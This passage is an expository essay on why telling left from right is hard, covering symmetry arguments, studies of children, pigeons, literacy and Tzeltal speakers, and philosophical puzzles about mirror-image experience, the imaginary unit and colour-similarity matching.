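An adult who taps a child's left hand and says "left" gives her the example that the learner on the telephone lacked. But to use the word the next day, the child has to tell her two sides apart on her own. In the late nineteenth century, the physicist Ernst Mach explained why this might be hard for an animal whose two halves match. *The Analysis of the Sensations* points out that the apparatus that moves the eyes is symmetrical about the middle of the head, so looking left and looking right should feel much alike. Mach thought this was why children confuse b with d, but not b with p.

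Mach thought people can tell left from right at all because the body, and especially the brain, is slightly asymmetrical, which leads most people to prefer the right hand. The psychologists Michael Corballis and Ivan Beale later turned his observation into a general argument, which they explained to a wider public in *On Telling Left From Right* (Scientific American, 1971).

### Why a symmetric body can't name b and d

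Corballis restates the argument in *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* (2018). It concerns an animal or machine in which every part, inside and out, has a matching part on the other side. Suppose such a machine says "bee" whenever it sees a b and "dee" whenever it sees a d. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Put a b straight in front of the machine. It says "bee".
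2. Now imagine the whole scene reflected in the plane that divides the machine in half. The b becomes a d, but the machine is unchanged, because its two halves have merely swapped places.
3. The spoken word is unchanged too. It is a pattern of sound in time, with no left or right side.
4. The laws that govern the machine's parts are the same for mirror images, since the weak force is far too feeble to matter here. So the real machine would do what the reflected one does, and say "bee" to a d.
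5. But we supposed that it says "dee" to a d. So no perfectly symmetric machine can name both letters correctly.

Let R stand for reflection and f(s) for the machine's response to a scene s. Because the machine is symmetric, f(Rs) = R(f(s)). Reflection doesn't change a spoken word, so R(f(s)) = f(s), and the machine says the same word for a scene and its reflection. If it responds partly at random, it will say "bee" equally often for b and d.

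The equation allows any response that has a side of its own. If a light on the left makes the machine turn left, a light on the right must make it turn right, which is just what a useful machine would do. Corballis says that a symmetric child could point to the round side of a b or a d, and still be unable to give the letters different names. A symmetric pigeon couldn't learn to peck at a line that slopes one way and ignore its mirror image, because pecking straight ahead has no side. (Artificial neural networks with this symmetry built in have the same limit.)

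Any difference between the two sides that the machine can detect removes the limit. According to a story Corballis repeats, the army of tsarist Russia drilled recruits with straw tied to one leg and hay to the other, so that a recruit no longer matched his mirror image. A window on one side of the room would also work, but only until he turned round. The sergeant still has to say which leg is called the left one, but the straw gives the recruit something to attach that label to.

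A symmetric child could become asymmetric by learning. A lesson in which she sees a b and hears "bee" is not a symmetric experience, and it could leave an asymmetric trace in her brain. The symmetry argument therefore shows only that a child who has learned the two names is no longer perfectly symmetric. It doesn't explain why the lesson should be difficult. Books show children thousands of letters, all the same way round, and many children still mix them up. Corballis concludes that the brain tends to restore its own symmetry as it stores a memory.

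### Reversed memories in pigeons

In 1970 Corballis and Beale proposed a way the brain could become symmetric again after one half stores a letter such as b. Many of the fibres that connect the two halves join mirror-image points, so a memory of b that passes across them will be stored in the other half as d. Two copies of b, one in each half, would not be symmetric, because reflection would turn both into d's.

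Pigeons are convenient for testing whether memories are reversed between the two halves of the brain, since each eye sends its signals entirely to the opposite half. Mello (1965) trained pigeons with one eye covered to peck at a key showing a sloping line. When she tested the other eye, they pecked most at the mirror-image slope. The memory may have been reversed or, as Beale and Corballis noted, the birds may have judged the line by its relation to the beak, which appears on opposite sides of the two eyes' fields of view.

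A later experiment by Beale and colleagues (1972) avoids that difficulty. They trained pigeons with both eyes open, and the birds pecked most at two slopes, the one they had learned and its mirror image. After the experimenters cut the fibres between the halves of the brain, the preference for the mirror image disappeared. This is fairly good evidence for the mechanism in pigeons. The results from mammals are less clear, because one study of monkeys found a reversal while others, in monkeys and cats, found that the memory did not cross at all. The argument about symmetric bodies holds whether or not this mechanism is correct.

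Treating mirror images alike is useful because the same animal shows one profile when it faces left and the other when it faces right, and an observer seldom needs to remember which way it was facing. The review *Written Language Acquisition Is Both Shaped by and Has an Impact on Brain Functioning and Cognition* reports that babies recognise mirror images as alike from three or four months of age.

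### How late people learn, and how often adults fail

Rudel and Teuber (1963) asked children to choose between two bars that sloped in opposite directions, and told them after each choice whether it was correct. Children aged three to five found this very difficult, as did many aged six to eight. The younger children had no trouble telling a horizontal bar from a vertical one.

Most children can label the left and right sides of their own bodies by about seven but don't reach adult accuracy until about twelve, according to *Understanding never events*, a paper on surgeons who confuse left and right.

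Adults sometimes confuse left and right too. In *Distinguishing left from right*, Van der Ham, Dijkerman and van Stralen (2021) asked 404 people in the Netherlands, aged 5 to 69, to rate how well they could identify left and right on a scale from 1 to 10, and 14.6 per cent gave themselves 5 or less. Of the 485 people who described how they tell left from right, 46 per cent said they just know, and 28 per cent think of the hand they write with. Another 13 per cent hold up a thumb and forefinger to see which hand makes an L, which works only if they remember which way an L faces.

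Ratings like these may reflect modesty as much as ability, so the researchers also tested 229 young adults. Each saw 60 drawings of a person with one hand coloured red, and said "left" or "right" as quickly and accurately as possible.

| Drawing, arms uncrossed | Women correct | Men correct |
|---|---|---|
| Figure seen from behind | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| Figure facing the viewer | 87.3% | 89.5% |

The lower row includes mistakes about whose left is meant. Even without that complication, about one answer in twenty in the upper row was wrong, though some of those errors may be due to haste.

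In a third experiment, 99 participants repeated the test with their arms crossed or their hands hidden under a cloth. Neither change affected their accuracy. Van der Ham and colleagues infer that people consult a stored representation of the body rather than checking where their hands are at that moment. They also cite a finding by Vingerhoets and Sarrechia that people whose two sides differ more in handedness, grip strength and sensitivity to touch have less trouble telling left from right. Mach's account predicts this, but a correlation can't establish that the asymmetry helps.

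### What learning to read changes

Almost all five-year-olds write backwards at some stage. This may have a different cause from confusing b and d on paper, since a child can apparently know what a letter looks like and still move the pencil the wrong way. Della Sala and Cubelli (2009) found mirror-writing no more common among children who had trouble telling mirror images apart than among those who didn't, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The magazine also reports that children as old as seven may write their names backwards if they have to start at a point that leaves no room to write forwards.

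Children learning to read can keep confusing mirror images through two or three years of practice. For a long time, researchers couldn't tell whether age or learning to read ended the confusion, because children get older as they learn. *A cultural side effect* describes experiments that separated the two effects by testing adults who had stayed illiterate for purely social and economic reasons. These adults were far worse than literate adults at distinguishing mirror images of abstract shapes and of pictures of tools, furniture and clothes. Adults who had missed school as children but later learned to read in special classes were also much better than the illiterate group. People who join such classes may differ from those who don't, but age alone doesn't teach the distinction.

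Mach guessed that learning to write teaches people to tell mirror images apart. He argued that once the right hand has learned to form a b, the sight of the letter is tied to an asymmetrical movement. Pegado, Nakamura and Hannagan (2014), in *How does literacy break mirror invariance in the visual system?*, make a similar suggestion. They add that the movements of speech may also help, because pupils usually learn to read, write and sound out letters together. Mach also thought people would keep confusing mirror images of figures that nobody writes, such as ornaments. The results with pictures of furniture suggest that the benefit of reading extends further than he expected.

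He was partly right, though, because literate adults often don't remember which way round a picture was. Standing and colleagues (1970) showed people 2,500 pictures and later tested their memory of them. It was excellent, but people were as likely to call a picture familiar when it was reversed as when it wasn't.

Brain scans suggest that readers distinguish a word from its mirror image more than they do a picture. Parts of the visual system respond less when the same thing appears twice in a row. Dehaene and colleagues (2010) found that in adult readers, a picture followed by its mirror image produced this weaker response, as if the picture had been repeated, but a word followed by its mirror image hardly did. Still, the older habit of treating mirror images as the same doesn't seem to vanish. *Mirror invariance dies hard during letter processing by dyslexic college students* reports that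 these students recognise words as accurately as other readers, yet still treat a letter such as f as equivalent to its mirror image. They don't do this with letters like b and d, whose mirror images are different letters.

### Naming the hands without dividing space

English speakers use "left" and "right" both for their hands and for regions of space, but a language can name the two hands without using those words for space. The Tzeltal speakers of Tenejapa, a Mayan community in southern Mexico, have names for the left hand (*xin k'ab*) and the right hand (*wa'el k'ab*). Brown and Levinson (1992), in *'Left' and 'right' in Tenejapa*, found no Tzeltal phrase for "to my left" or "to the left of the tree". When they gave speakers tasks that would be easy to solve with left and right, such as describing the position of someone's arms and legs, the speakers used other means, even where Tzeltal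 has words for left and right.

One of these means is the slope of the land. Tenejapans describe things as uphill or downhill of one another, including small objects close at hand. This distinguishes one horizontal direction from its opposite, but Tzeltal has a single word for both directions across the slope. This is much like the problem on the telephone, with uphill in place of front. Tenejapans show which way across the slope they mean by naming something particular, such as the sunset or a red cliff. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* reports that Tzeltal speakers make more errors on tasks laid out from east to west, the two directions that share a word in Tzeltal.

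People elsewhere also prefer fixed bearings. Nautilus' *Framing the World in Terms of "Left" and "Right" Is Stranger Than You Think* (2016) describes a 2009 experiment in which a researcher taught children a dance where they moved their clasped hands left, right, left, left. He then turned each child to face the other way and asked for the dance again. Most of the 50 German children again moved their hands left, right, left, left. Most of the 35 children from a hunter-gatherer community in northern Namibia swapped left and right, which kept their hands moving towards the same parts of the landscape.

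Language may not be the whole explanation, because younger English-speaking children do something similar. Shusterman and Li touched the arms of 20 American four-year-olds and called one the "ziv" arm and the other the "kern" arm. After turning round, the children raised the wrong arm 73 per cent of the time when asked for the ziv arm. They seem to have taken "ziv" to mean something like "north", or perhaps "the side by the door". A single tap on the arm fits either that meaning or "left", so an adult teaching "left" by showing has to turn the child round and tap the same arm again.

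### Does orientation begin from the body?

In his 1768 essay on hands, Kant also claimed that all our directions depend on three planes through the body, which separate up from down, front from back and left from right. He added that nobody could tell the points of the compass apart without first telling left from right. Mensch (2019), in *Embodied Cognition in Berkeley and Kant*, argues that Kant's treatment of incongruent counterparts has to rely on proprioception, the sense of one's own body from within. This sense may not be enough for everyone. Sigmund Freud wrote to a friend that as a child he had to think which hand was his right, because "no organic feeling told me".

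Levinson and Brown (1994) argue in *Immanuel Kant among the Tenejapans* that Kant was wrong to consider the division of space into left and right an essential human intuition, since Tenejapans describe places precisely without it. But they also found that Tenejapans are remarkably indifferent to the difference between mirror images, so they think Kant may have been right that noticing this difference is closely connected with a whole system of thinking about space.

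The second half of the conclusion is less certain than the first. Illiterate adults also have trouble telling mirror images apart, so a lack of schooling could lead a community to treat them as the same, whatever words it had for directions.

Other psychologists dispute how much the Tzeltal vocabulary reveals about thought. Li, Abarbanell and colleagues (2011) gave Tzeltal-speaking adults tasks that required reasoning from their own left and right. The adults did this easily, and sometimes found it easier than using fixed bearings. They could therefore draw the distinction even though they don't habitually use it. Tenejapans also know which hand is which, so a defender of Kant can say that they meet his condition for telling the points of the compass apart, even if they rarely mention the difference.

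Whether that condition is necessary depends on how someone gets her bearings. A person who saw the sun rise and has kept track of her turns since then can point east without thinking about her hands. One Tenejapan could reportedly still point downhill after people had blindfolded him in a dark house and spun him round more than twenty times. But suppose a traveller wakes on a flat, featureless plain under thick cloud, with a compass needle that shows only which way is north. If she faces north, everything she can see is the same on both sides. A perfectly symmetric traveller couldn't point to just one side, because her response would have to be symmetric too. An ordinary traveller can find east if she remembers that it is on the side of her writing hand when she faces north. In this situation Kant is right that she has to tell her hands apart first, though she doesn't need words for left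 and right.

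## Whether a mirror-image person would experience left as we experience right

The traveller on the plain could tell her two sides apart because they differed, and so could her mirror image. It is less clear how a mirror-image person would experience left and right. In *A Puzzle About the Experience of Left and Right*, Brian Cutter (2021) imagines a distant planet, an exact mirror image of Earth. People there have their hearts on the right, most of them write with the left hand, and their English runs from right to left. You have a twin there whose whole body, including her brain, is a mirror image of yours.

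You and your mirror-image twin each look at a blank black screen. A light flashes on the left side of yours and, at the same moment, on the right side of hers. Her experience might be like yours, or like the one you would have had if the flash had been on your right. She then says, "That was on my left," which raises the further question of whether she is wrong.

### Which side the twin calls left

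It is easier to say what your twin means by "left". She learned the word from an adult who tapped the hand on the same side as her heart, and everyone on her planet uses it for that side. We would call it her right side, but in her language "left" is the correct word for it, so what she says is true. Cutter compares "left" with "Australian", which you use for people from Australia on Earth and your twin uses for people from the matching country on her planet.

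Chalmers (2019), in *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience*, reaches the same conclusion about a slightly different planet. Its surroundings are mirrored, but its people have brains like ours and wear devices from birth that reverse what they sense and how they move. He compares their word "left" to the word "water" in Hilary Putnam's story of a planet where people use "water" to refer to a different liquid that looks and behaves just like water.

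You and your twin could talk by radio for years without noticing that you use "left" for opposite sides. You would agree that the heart is on the left and that most people write with the right hand. The cobalt experiment would reveal the difference if the atoms on her planet behave like ours. The wire in her laboratory would move to the side we call left, and she would report that it moved to the right. The laws of nature would have to switch handedness somewhere between the two planets for hers to mirror ours in this respect too. Cutter thinks an approximate mirror image is enough for his purposes, because such tiny differences between atoms are unlikely to change what anyone experiences.

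### A mirror copy on Earth

Lee (2006), in *The Experience of Left and Right*, asks about a mirror-image person in ordinary surroundings. Suppose someone makes a mirror copy of you while your eyes are shut, and the two of you are about to look at a sign that reads MIT. Each of these letters looks the same in a mirror, so the mirror image of the whole sign reads TIM. Lee argues that you and your copy will have reversed experiences of the sign:

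1. Handedness is only a relation between things. So a universe and its mirror image are one physical possibility described in two ways.
2. What people experience depends entirely on the physical facts about the universe.
3. If someone had reversed everything around you before you opened your eyes, you would have seen TIM, and your experience would have been the reverse of the one you actually have.
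4. You in a reversed world are the mirror image of your copy in the actual world. By step 1, these two situations are physically the same.
5. So, by step 2, they involve the same experience. Your copy, looking at the actual sign, has the experience that you would have had of the reversed one.

Your mirror-image copy would reach left for a cup on her left, because the nerves that control her muscles are reversed along with everything else. Print and familiar rooms would look backwards to her at first, because she remembers them the other way round. Lee thinks she would get used to this without her experience of left and right reversing. He points out that someone who can't remember how to unlock her own front door can still see left and right normally.

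He illustrates the argument with imaginary people whose heads are red on the left side and white on the right. When one of them looks at a room, its image appears on her forehead, with things to her left on the left side. Her experience depends only on which parts of the image fall on red and which on white. A mirror copy of her has the red on the right.

| Head | Room with bed on the left, kite on the right | Mirror image of that room |
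|---|---|---|
| Red on the left, white on the right | Bed on red, kite on white | Bed on white, kite on red |
| Mirror copy, white on the left, red on the right | Bed on white, kite on red | Bed on red, kite on white |
| Red on both sides | Bed on red, kite on red | Bed on red, kite on red |

In either room, the copy's forehead has the same combination of objects and colours as the original's forehead has in that room's mirror image. So each room looks to the copy the way its mirror image looks to the original.

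A philosopher who thinks that left and right hands differ intrinsically can reject step 1 by saying that mirror-image brains have opposite experiences. You and your copy would then see the sign the same way. But Lee describes another case in which this philosopher may have to accept a reversal. Suppose a surgeon crosses all the copy's nerves, so that the copy's left thumb is connected to the part of the brain that used to serve the right thumb. When you both look at the same thing, the copy's brain now does the mirror image of what yours does. If experience depends on the brain alone, the copy's experience is the reverse of yours.

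### Does the brain have to be asymmetric?

A person whose head is red on both sides gets images from the two rooms that are mirror images of each other. If handedness is only a relation, these are the same physical state, so she has the same experience in both rooms. Lee concludes that anyone who experiences a room and its mirror image differently must have been asymmetric before she looked. Corballis's symmetric machine couldn't give b and d different names, and on this argument a symmetric person couldn't even experience them differently. So you could apparently work out that your brain is asymmetric just by noticing that a room and its mirror image look different to you.

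The symmetric person's experience is hard to imagine. Lee compares her to someone who can't tell red from green. That person's experience of color is less definite than ours, so red and green things look neither red nor green to them. The symmetric person's experience of left and right would likewise be less definite.

Lee sees a difficulty with this. If you showed the symmetric person MIT and then TIM, she might well notice that the sign had changed. But it would be odd to say that she saw the second sign as facing a particular way and not the first. Lee ends with five possible positions. He finds them all bizarre, and only one implies that the brain must be asymmetric.

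Another of the five is that handedness is intrinsic and affects experience. Lee suggests that physics gives some support to intrinsic handedness, since the weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Baker (2012), in *"The Experience of Left and Right" Meets the Physics of Left and Right*, replies that it doesn't. If handedness were intrinsic, a world in which right-handed decays produce electrons and left-handed decays produce positrons would be distinct from a world in which the reverse is true. Baker thinks these are one world described twice. Both descriptions agree that decays producing electrons have the opposite handedness to those producing positrons, which is all that experimenters have observed. Saunders (2007), in *Mirroring as an A Priori Symmetry*, also defends a relational account of "left" and "right" that covers theories in which mirror symmetry fails.

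Baker accepts that handedness is relational, but he denies that we can infer anything from this about the shape of the brain. One of two unstated assumptions he finds in the argument is that the symmetric person's experience is reliable. She might instead have the experience you have when you see "MIT" whichever sign is in front of her. Her experience would then be as definite as yours but often wrong.

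The other assumption is that her whole body is symmetric, including her eyes. Baker imagines a man with a symmetric brain and lopsided triangular eyes. When he looks at MIT, his eyes give his brain a positive charge, and when he looks at TIM, they give it a negative one. An electric charge has no left or right side, so his brain stays symmetric while he reliably experiences MIT and TIM differently. This seems to fully answer the claim about brains. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that a person who reliably perceives the difference between left and right needs an asymmetry somewhere that affects her brain, but most people could have guessed that without an argument about experience.

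The philosopher Jonathan Simon also resists the inference from experience to an asymmetric brain. According to Cutter, he is sympathetic to the idea that seeing a flash on the left feels no different from seeing one on the right. If that idea is correct, experience has no asymmetry that an asymmetric brain would need to explain.

### Four claims that can't all be true

Cutter argues that your twin on the mirror-image planet experiences her flash just as you experience yours. If handedness is only a relation, you and she are physical duplicates in duplicate surroundings. Philosophers disagree about whether experience depends on the brain alone or also on its surroundings, but on either view your experiences should be the same. To strengthen the case, he supposes that the whole universe is symmetric about a plane beyond the farthest galaxies we can see, and that your twin lives on the other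 side. Then your situation and hers don't differ physically at all, so anyone who thinks physical facts settle what people experience has to agree that your experiences are alike.

The trouble is that this conclusion, the first in the list below, conflicts with three other claims that are hard to give up:

1. Your twin's experience feels exactly like yours.
2. Your experience and hers are either both accurate or both inaccurate.
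3. Your experience is accurate.
4. Any experience that feels exactly like yours is accurate only if there is a flash on the left of the person having it.

If your experience is accurate, so is hers. Since hers feels like yours, claim 4 implies that her flash was on her left, but it was on her right.

Cutter considers rejecting claim 2 the least promising option. It would mean that one of you sees the flash correctly and the other is under an illusion, although nothing about either of you in the symmetric universe could explain why.

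One could reject claim 1 by following Parsons, who holds that left and right hands differ intrinsically and that hands in a twisted space have a third shape. Cutter replies with a thought experiment. Suppose a hand of this third kind exists alongside an ordinary left and right hand, and that hands can overlap. The third hand starts in exactly the same place as the right hand and can travel along some path until it matches the left. If the right hand travels with it, staying in the same place as the third hand all the way, it ends up matching the left hand too, so the two ordinary hands must have had the same intrinsic shape all along. Parsons can avoid this conclusion by saying that the different kinds of hand can't exist together, which is one of the awkward consequences he already acknowledges.

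Another way to reject claim 1 is to accept dualism, the view that experience is something over and above the physical world. But dualists usually accept that laws connect brains with experiences, and Cutter sees no reason why such laws would apply differently to your twin than to you.

Cutter thinks, very tentatively, that the best response is to reject claim 3, even though this seems to imply that nothing is ever on anyone's left. He adapts an idea that Chalmers applied to colour. Your experience presents the flash as having a simple quality of leftness, which nothing really has. But your word "left" refers to the ordinary spatial relation that normally causes such experiences, so you can still truly say that the flash was on your left. The drawback is that vision never shows us where things really are, which Cutter says would make it less like a window and more like a virtual-reality headset.

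The simplest of several ways to reject claim 4 is to say that the same feeling can represent different things in different people. In you it represents a flash on the left, because flashes on the left normally cause it in you, while in your twin it represents a flash on the right. This means giving up intentionalism, the view that what an experience is like consists in what it represents, which Cutter has defended elsewhere.

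An intentionalist might say instead that your experience represents only how the flash relates to other things, for example that it is nearer the hand with your wedding ring. Your twin wears her ring on the other hand, so her experience would be accurate too. Cutter objects that left and right would still feel different if you took off the ring and held your body as symmetrically as you could. Your heart is on one side and you may have more freckles on one arm, but you are unlikely to be aware of these every time you see a flash.

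He thinks a more promising version is that your experience represents the flash as something that tends to cause experiences of this kind in you. Your twin's flash tends to cause them in her, so both experiences are accurate. But then, if one hand looks left and another looks right, it wouldn't follow that they really differ in handedness.

Cutter concludes that intentionalism is false unless the spatial properties that experience presents to us are mind-dependent or illusory. Giving up intentionalism seems the better option. The word "left" stands for one side in your language and the opposite side in your twin's, without either of you being mistaken, and it is no stranger for a feeling to stand for different sides in the two of you. Intentionalists will reply that a feeling isn't like a word, because seeing the flash seems to show you the side itself. But your twin would say the same about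 her experience, which would be showing her the other side.

### Could everyone be wrong about which side is left?

Chalmers asks whether everything that has ever appeared to be on your left might really have been on your right. Something like this happens to people who put on lenses that swap left and right. They see things on the wrong side until they adapt after some days. He then imagines a newborn baby who wears such lenses for life, together with devices that reverse her other senses and her movements. It might seem that she would live her whole life under an illusion.

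Chalmers thinks a mirror-image person would not experience left as we experience right. If a reversal between the eyes and the brain were enough to make someone permanently wrong about which side is left, all of us might be wrong, because evolution could have introduced such a reversal long ago. The image on the retina is upside down, for example. If we were wrong, we would have no easy way to find out.

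Chalmers's explanation is that an experience of left represents whatever relation normally causes it. The baby's experiences when things are on her left may feel like yours when things are on your right, but they represent left because things on her left normally cause them. A flash can still fool someone occasionally, but on this view an experience can't represent the opposite of the relation that normally causes it. Chalmers doesn't claim to be certain, because his case rests partly on the evidence from physics that handedness is relational.

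A single learner can mix up the words "left" and "right", but a whole community can't be wrong about which side it calls left.

### Agreement about the word, agreement about the experience

Suppose your mirror copy was born on Earth and grew up here, seeing and hearing the same things as you. An adult tapped her left hand and said "left". She now raises the correct hand whenever anyone asks, and gives correct directions to the station. According to Lee's argument, someone who starts life as your mirror image and meets the same surroundings will have experiences that are the reverse of yours. What she experiences when she sees her left hand is like what you experience when you see your right hand. The two of you would never disagree about which hand was which, and no conversation would reveal the difference. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* covers Locke's older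 case, in which strawberries look to one person the way grass looks to another.)

If a mirror-image person could experience left as we experience right, the fact that two people use "left" the same way doesn't show that they experience it the same way. Lee has heard of left-handed people whose brains are roughly mirror images of the usual layout, and says some might take this as evidence that their experience is reversed. But his argument requires an exact mirror image, so it supports no definite conclusion about these people.

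Even if your mirror-image copy experienced left as you experience right, people could still explain the word "left" to her. An adult taught her as a child to apply it to one side of her body, and she applies it to the correct side. Neither of them had to know how that side felt to the other person.

*Does it feel any different to be reverse chiral life*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more extreme possibility, in which someone is physically identical to an ordinary person, handedness included, but has mirrored experiences. Only a dualist could accept that. Lee's argument doesn't require dualism, because his copy differs from you physically once you have both looked at the same sign.

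Some philosophers deny that even Lee's kind of reversal is possible. If the experience of seeing something on the left consists in correctly representing it as on the left, then you and your copy have the same experience whenever you both see the same flash correctly. Lee replies that if this view is combined with intrinsic handedness, two people could be in exactly the same brain state, both seeing accurately, and still have different experiences.

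Others hold that there is no fact about whether one person's experience is the same as another's or the reverse of it. On this view, which Lee calls the Frege-Schlick view, experiences are alike or different only in how the person having them would classify them, so comparisons between people make no sense. Lee regards this view as a last resort, because we seem to make such comparisons in everyday life.

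Chalmers takes the Frege-Schlick view seriously but prefers to deny that left has a feeling of its own. He considers a symmetric person in a symmetric universe, where a random event causes a flash on one side. If handedness is relational, there is only one physically possible outcome, because the two apparent outcomes are mirror images. He argues that the person could therefore have only one experience, and tentatively concludes that the same is true of us. Left and right feel different because of our memories, habits and associations, such as which hand we use for tennis. If all of these were reversed along with everything else, nothing would feel different.

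Lee and Cutter both find this incredible, and Cutter reports that most of the philosophers of mind he has asked agree with him. It seems obvious that a flash on the left and a flash on the right look different. Chalmers accepts that two flashes differ within a single stream of experience, where the second appears on the opposite side from the first. He denies only that a flash seen entirely on its own would feel different if it were on the other side. Nobody can check this by comparing two flashes, because remembering one while thinking about the other puts both in a single stream, so introspection is weaker evidence against him than it first appears.

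## Other pairs that description may leave unlabelled

The symmetry theorem also applies to pairs other than left and right. For any pair of words, we can ask whether swapping what they name would preserve every relation in the description and, if so, what further fact would rule out the swap.

### The two square roots of −1

No real number has a negative square, so mathematicians add a new number, i, with i² = −1. This gives the complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where a and b are real. But (−i)² is also −1, so "the number whose square is −1" fits both i and −i.

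Describing them at greater length doesn't help. Take the rule that sends a + bi to a − bi, which exchanges i with −i and leaves the real numbers alone. It clearly preserves addition. To check multiplication, compare two products:

- (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i
- (a − bi)(c − di) = (ac − bd) − (ad + bc)i

Applying the rule to the first product gives the second, so the rule is a symmetry of complex arithmetic. No formula that uses only addition, multiplication and real numbers is true of i and false of −i.

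Among the numbers a + b√2, where a and b are fractions, exchanging √2 with −√2 is a symmetry, by much the same calculation as for i and −i. But among all the real numbers, we can distinguish the two, because √2 is the square of a real number and −√2 isn't. This test doesn't distinguish i from −i, because every complex number is the square of a complex number.

The logician Gottlob Frege wrote in 1884 that points in space are indistinguishable when taken one at a time, whereas each number has its own peculiarities. In a 1996 paper on Frege and the complex numbers, the philosopher Robert Brandom objected that i and −i, the two square roots of −1, have no peculiarities that distinguish them from each other. On his account, we can specify them only hypothetically. If we suppose that one of them is i, we can say which is −i and which number is 3 + 2i.

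Shapiro (2012), in *An “i” for an i*, suggests that i works like a parameter in natural deduction, a formal system modelled on ordinary reasoning. Suppose someone knows only that a village has at least one baker, and that all bakers get up early. She might reason, "Call one of the bakers B. B gets up early, so somebody in the village does." The argument works whichever baker B is, because it uses only the fact that B is a baker. In a formal proof, B disappears before the conclusion, but mathematicians have kept i for centuries and state theorems about it. This is harmless, because a theorem about i stays true if −i replaces i throughout. For example, e^(iπ) and e^(−iπ) both equal −1.

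Philosophers disagree about what "i" refers to. Some think it refers to one of the two square roots of −1, although nobody could know which, and others think it refers to neither. Mathematicians can ignore the dispute. The equation x² − 2x + 5 = 0 has the solutions 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i, and two mathematicians who had attached "i" to opposite roots would write down the same pair. In a similar way, many physicists describe a vibration of frequency ω by e^(−iωt), while electrical engineers use e^(jωt), where j is their letter for a square root of −1. They translate by replacing i with −j, and they predict the same currents.

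The learner on the telephone needs a label because she has to do something outside the description, such as raise one particular arm when told "Raise your left hand." The same problem arises when someone uses the letter i to give directions. Mathematicians usually draw the complex numbers on a plane so that multiplying by i is a quarter-turn anticlockwise. Suppose the speaker tells the learner to imagine this plane on her floor, with 1 straight ahead of her, and to turn towards i. By the usual convention she should turn left, but she could know every theorem of complex arithmetic and still turn right.

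### Matching colours without their names

Suppose the learner sees colours normally but has never heard their names. She and the speaker have identical sets of 93 coloured cards. He is not allowed to mention tomatoes or wavelengths, but he can tell her how similar the colours are, for example that red is closer to pink than to green.

If the colours formed an evenly spaced circle, this would not be enough, because she could rotate or flip the circle without changing any of the similarities. But the colours people see are less regular. For instance, the strongest yellow is much lighter than the strongest blue. If the arrangement is lopsided enough, only one way of assigning the names will fit.

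Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, tested whether people's judgements are lopsided in this way. They recruited 426 people with ordinary colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had trouble with red and green. Participants rated how different the two colours in a pair looked. There are 4,371 possible pairs, counting each colour with itself, and nobody rated more than 162, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time.

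For each group, they placed 93 points in a space of 20 dimensions so that the distances between the points fitted the ratings. They then removed the names and had a computer match one group's points to another's by distance alone. Let D(a, b) be the distance between colours a and b in the first group, and D′(c, d) the distance between c and d in the second. The computer chooses weights Γ, where Γ(a, c) says how strongly it matches a with c, so as to make the following sum small:

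Σ (D(a, b) − D′(c, d))² × Γ(a, c) × Γ(b, d)

The sum is large if the computer matches two similar colours with two dissimilar ones. The researchers used the names again only at the end, to count how often the computer had matched a colour with itself. They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups for each kind of comparison.

| Groups compared | Correct colour is the best match | Correct colour is in the best three | Correct colour is in the best five |
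|---|---|---|---|
| Both with ordinary colour vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Both colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One of each | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

In the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025), the computer found the exact colour only about half the time for people with ordinary vision, but it rarely missed by much. It matched red with the same red or with similar reddish colours. If red and green were interchangeable, it would often have matched reds with greens.

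So the speaker could teach the learner roughly which cards to call "red" by describing similarities, provided that she sees colours as he does. A colour-blind learner would probably fail. Reds and greens look similar to her, so his description doesn't fit the colours she sees, even though her ratings and his would agree fairly well overall. (The correlation between one colour-blind group and one with ordinary vision was 0.66.)

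The same method wouldn't help with hands, because it uses only distances. It would correctly match every corner of the figure of rods to its counterpart in the mirror image, since C is three units from O in both, and the sum would be zero. The learner could use it to identify each corner, but not to work out which of the two figures she had built.

### Could someone's red still be your green?

The Kawakita study bears on Locke's case of inverted colours. If somebody's experiences of red and green were swapped, she would still call tomatoes red. But because the arrangement of colours is asymmetrical, her judgements of similarity should differ from other people's, and matching her judgements to theirs without using colour names could reveal the swap.

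The results are evidence against such exchanges being common, but they can't rule out a few cases, because one unusual person would have little effect on an average across 128 people. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that they would need more than 4,000 ratings from each person to match individuals. They also say that matching structures are necessary for two people to have the same experiences, but not sufficient.

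It isn't sufficient, as shown by a comparison between people and language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate the same 93 colours, identified only by their web colour codes.

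| Source of the ratings or distances | Correlation with people's ratings | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5, an earlier model | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB, a standard numerical scale for colours | 0.71 | 4.3% |

GPT-4's rate is higher than the rate between two groups of people, probably because this comparison used all 426 people with ordinary vision and a GPT-4 rating for every pair. LAB's distances correlate with people's ratings almost as well as GPT-4's ratings do, yet they give hardly any correct matches. Identifying individual colours depends on finer details, so general agreement isn't enough.

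Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, points out that such a match doesn't show that language models experience colour, and Kawakita and colleagues agree. If a program can have the same structure with no experience at all, it seems at least possible that two people could have the same structure with different experiences. The learner could still get the labels right, because she only needs to put the word "red" on the same card as the speaker does, however the card looks to her.

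### True and false

Suppose the stranger on the distant planet receives a page of human logic and tries to work out its symbols. It has two values, ▲ and ▼, and an operation that combines them:

| | ▲ | ▼ |
|---|---|---|
| **▲** | ▲ | ▼ |
| **▼** | ▼ | ▼ |

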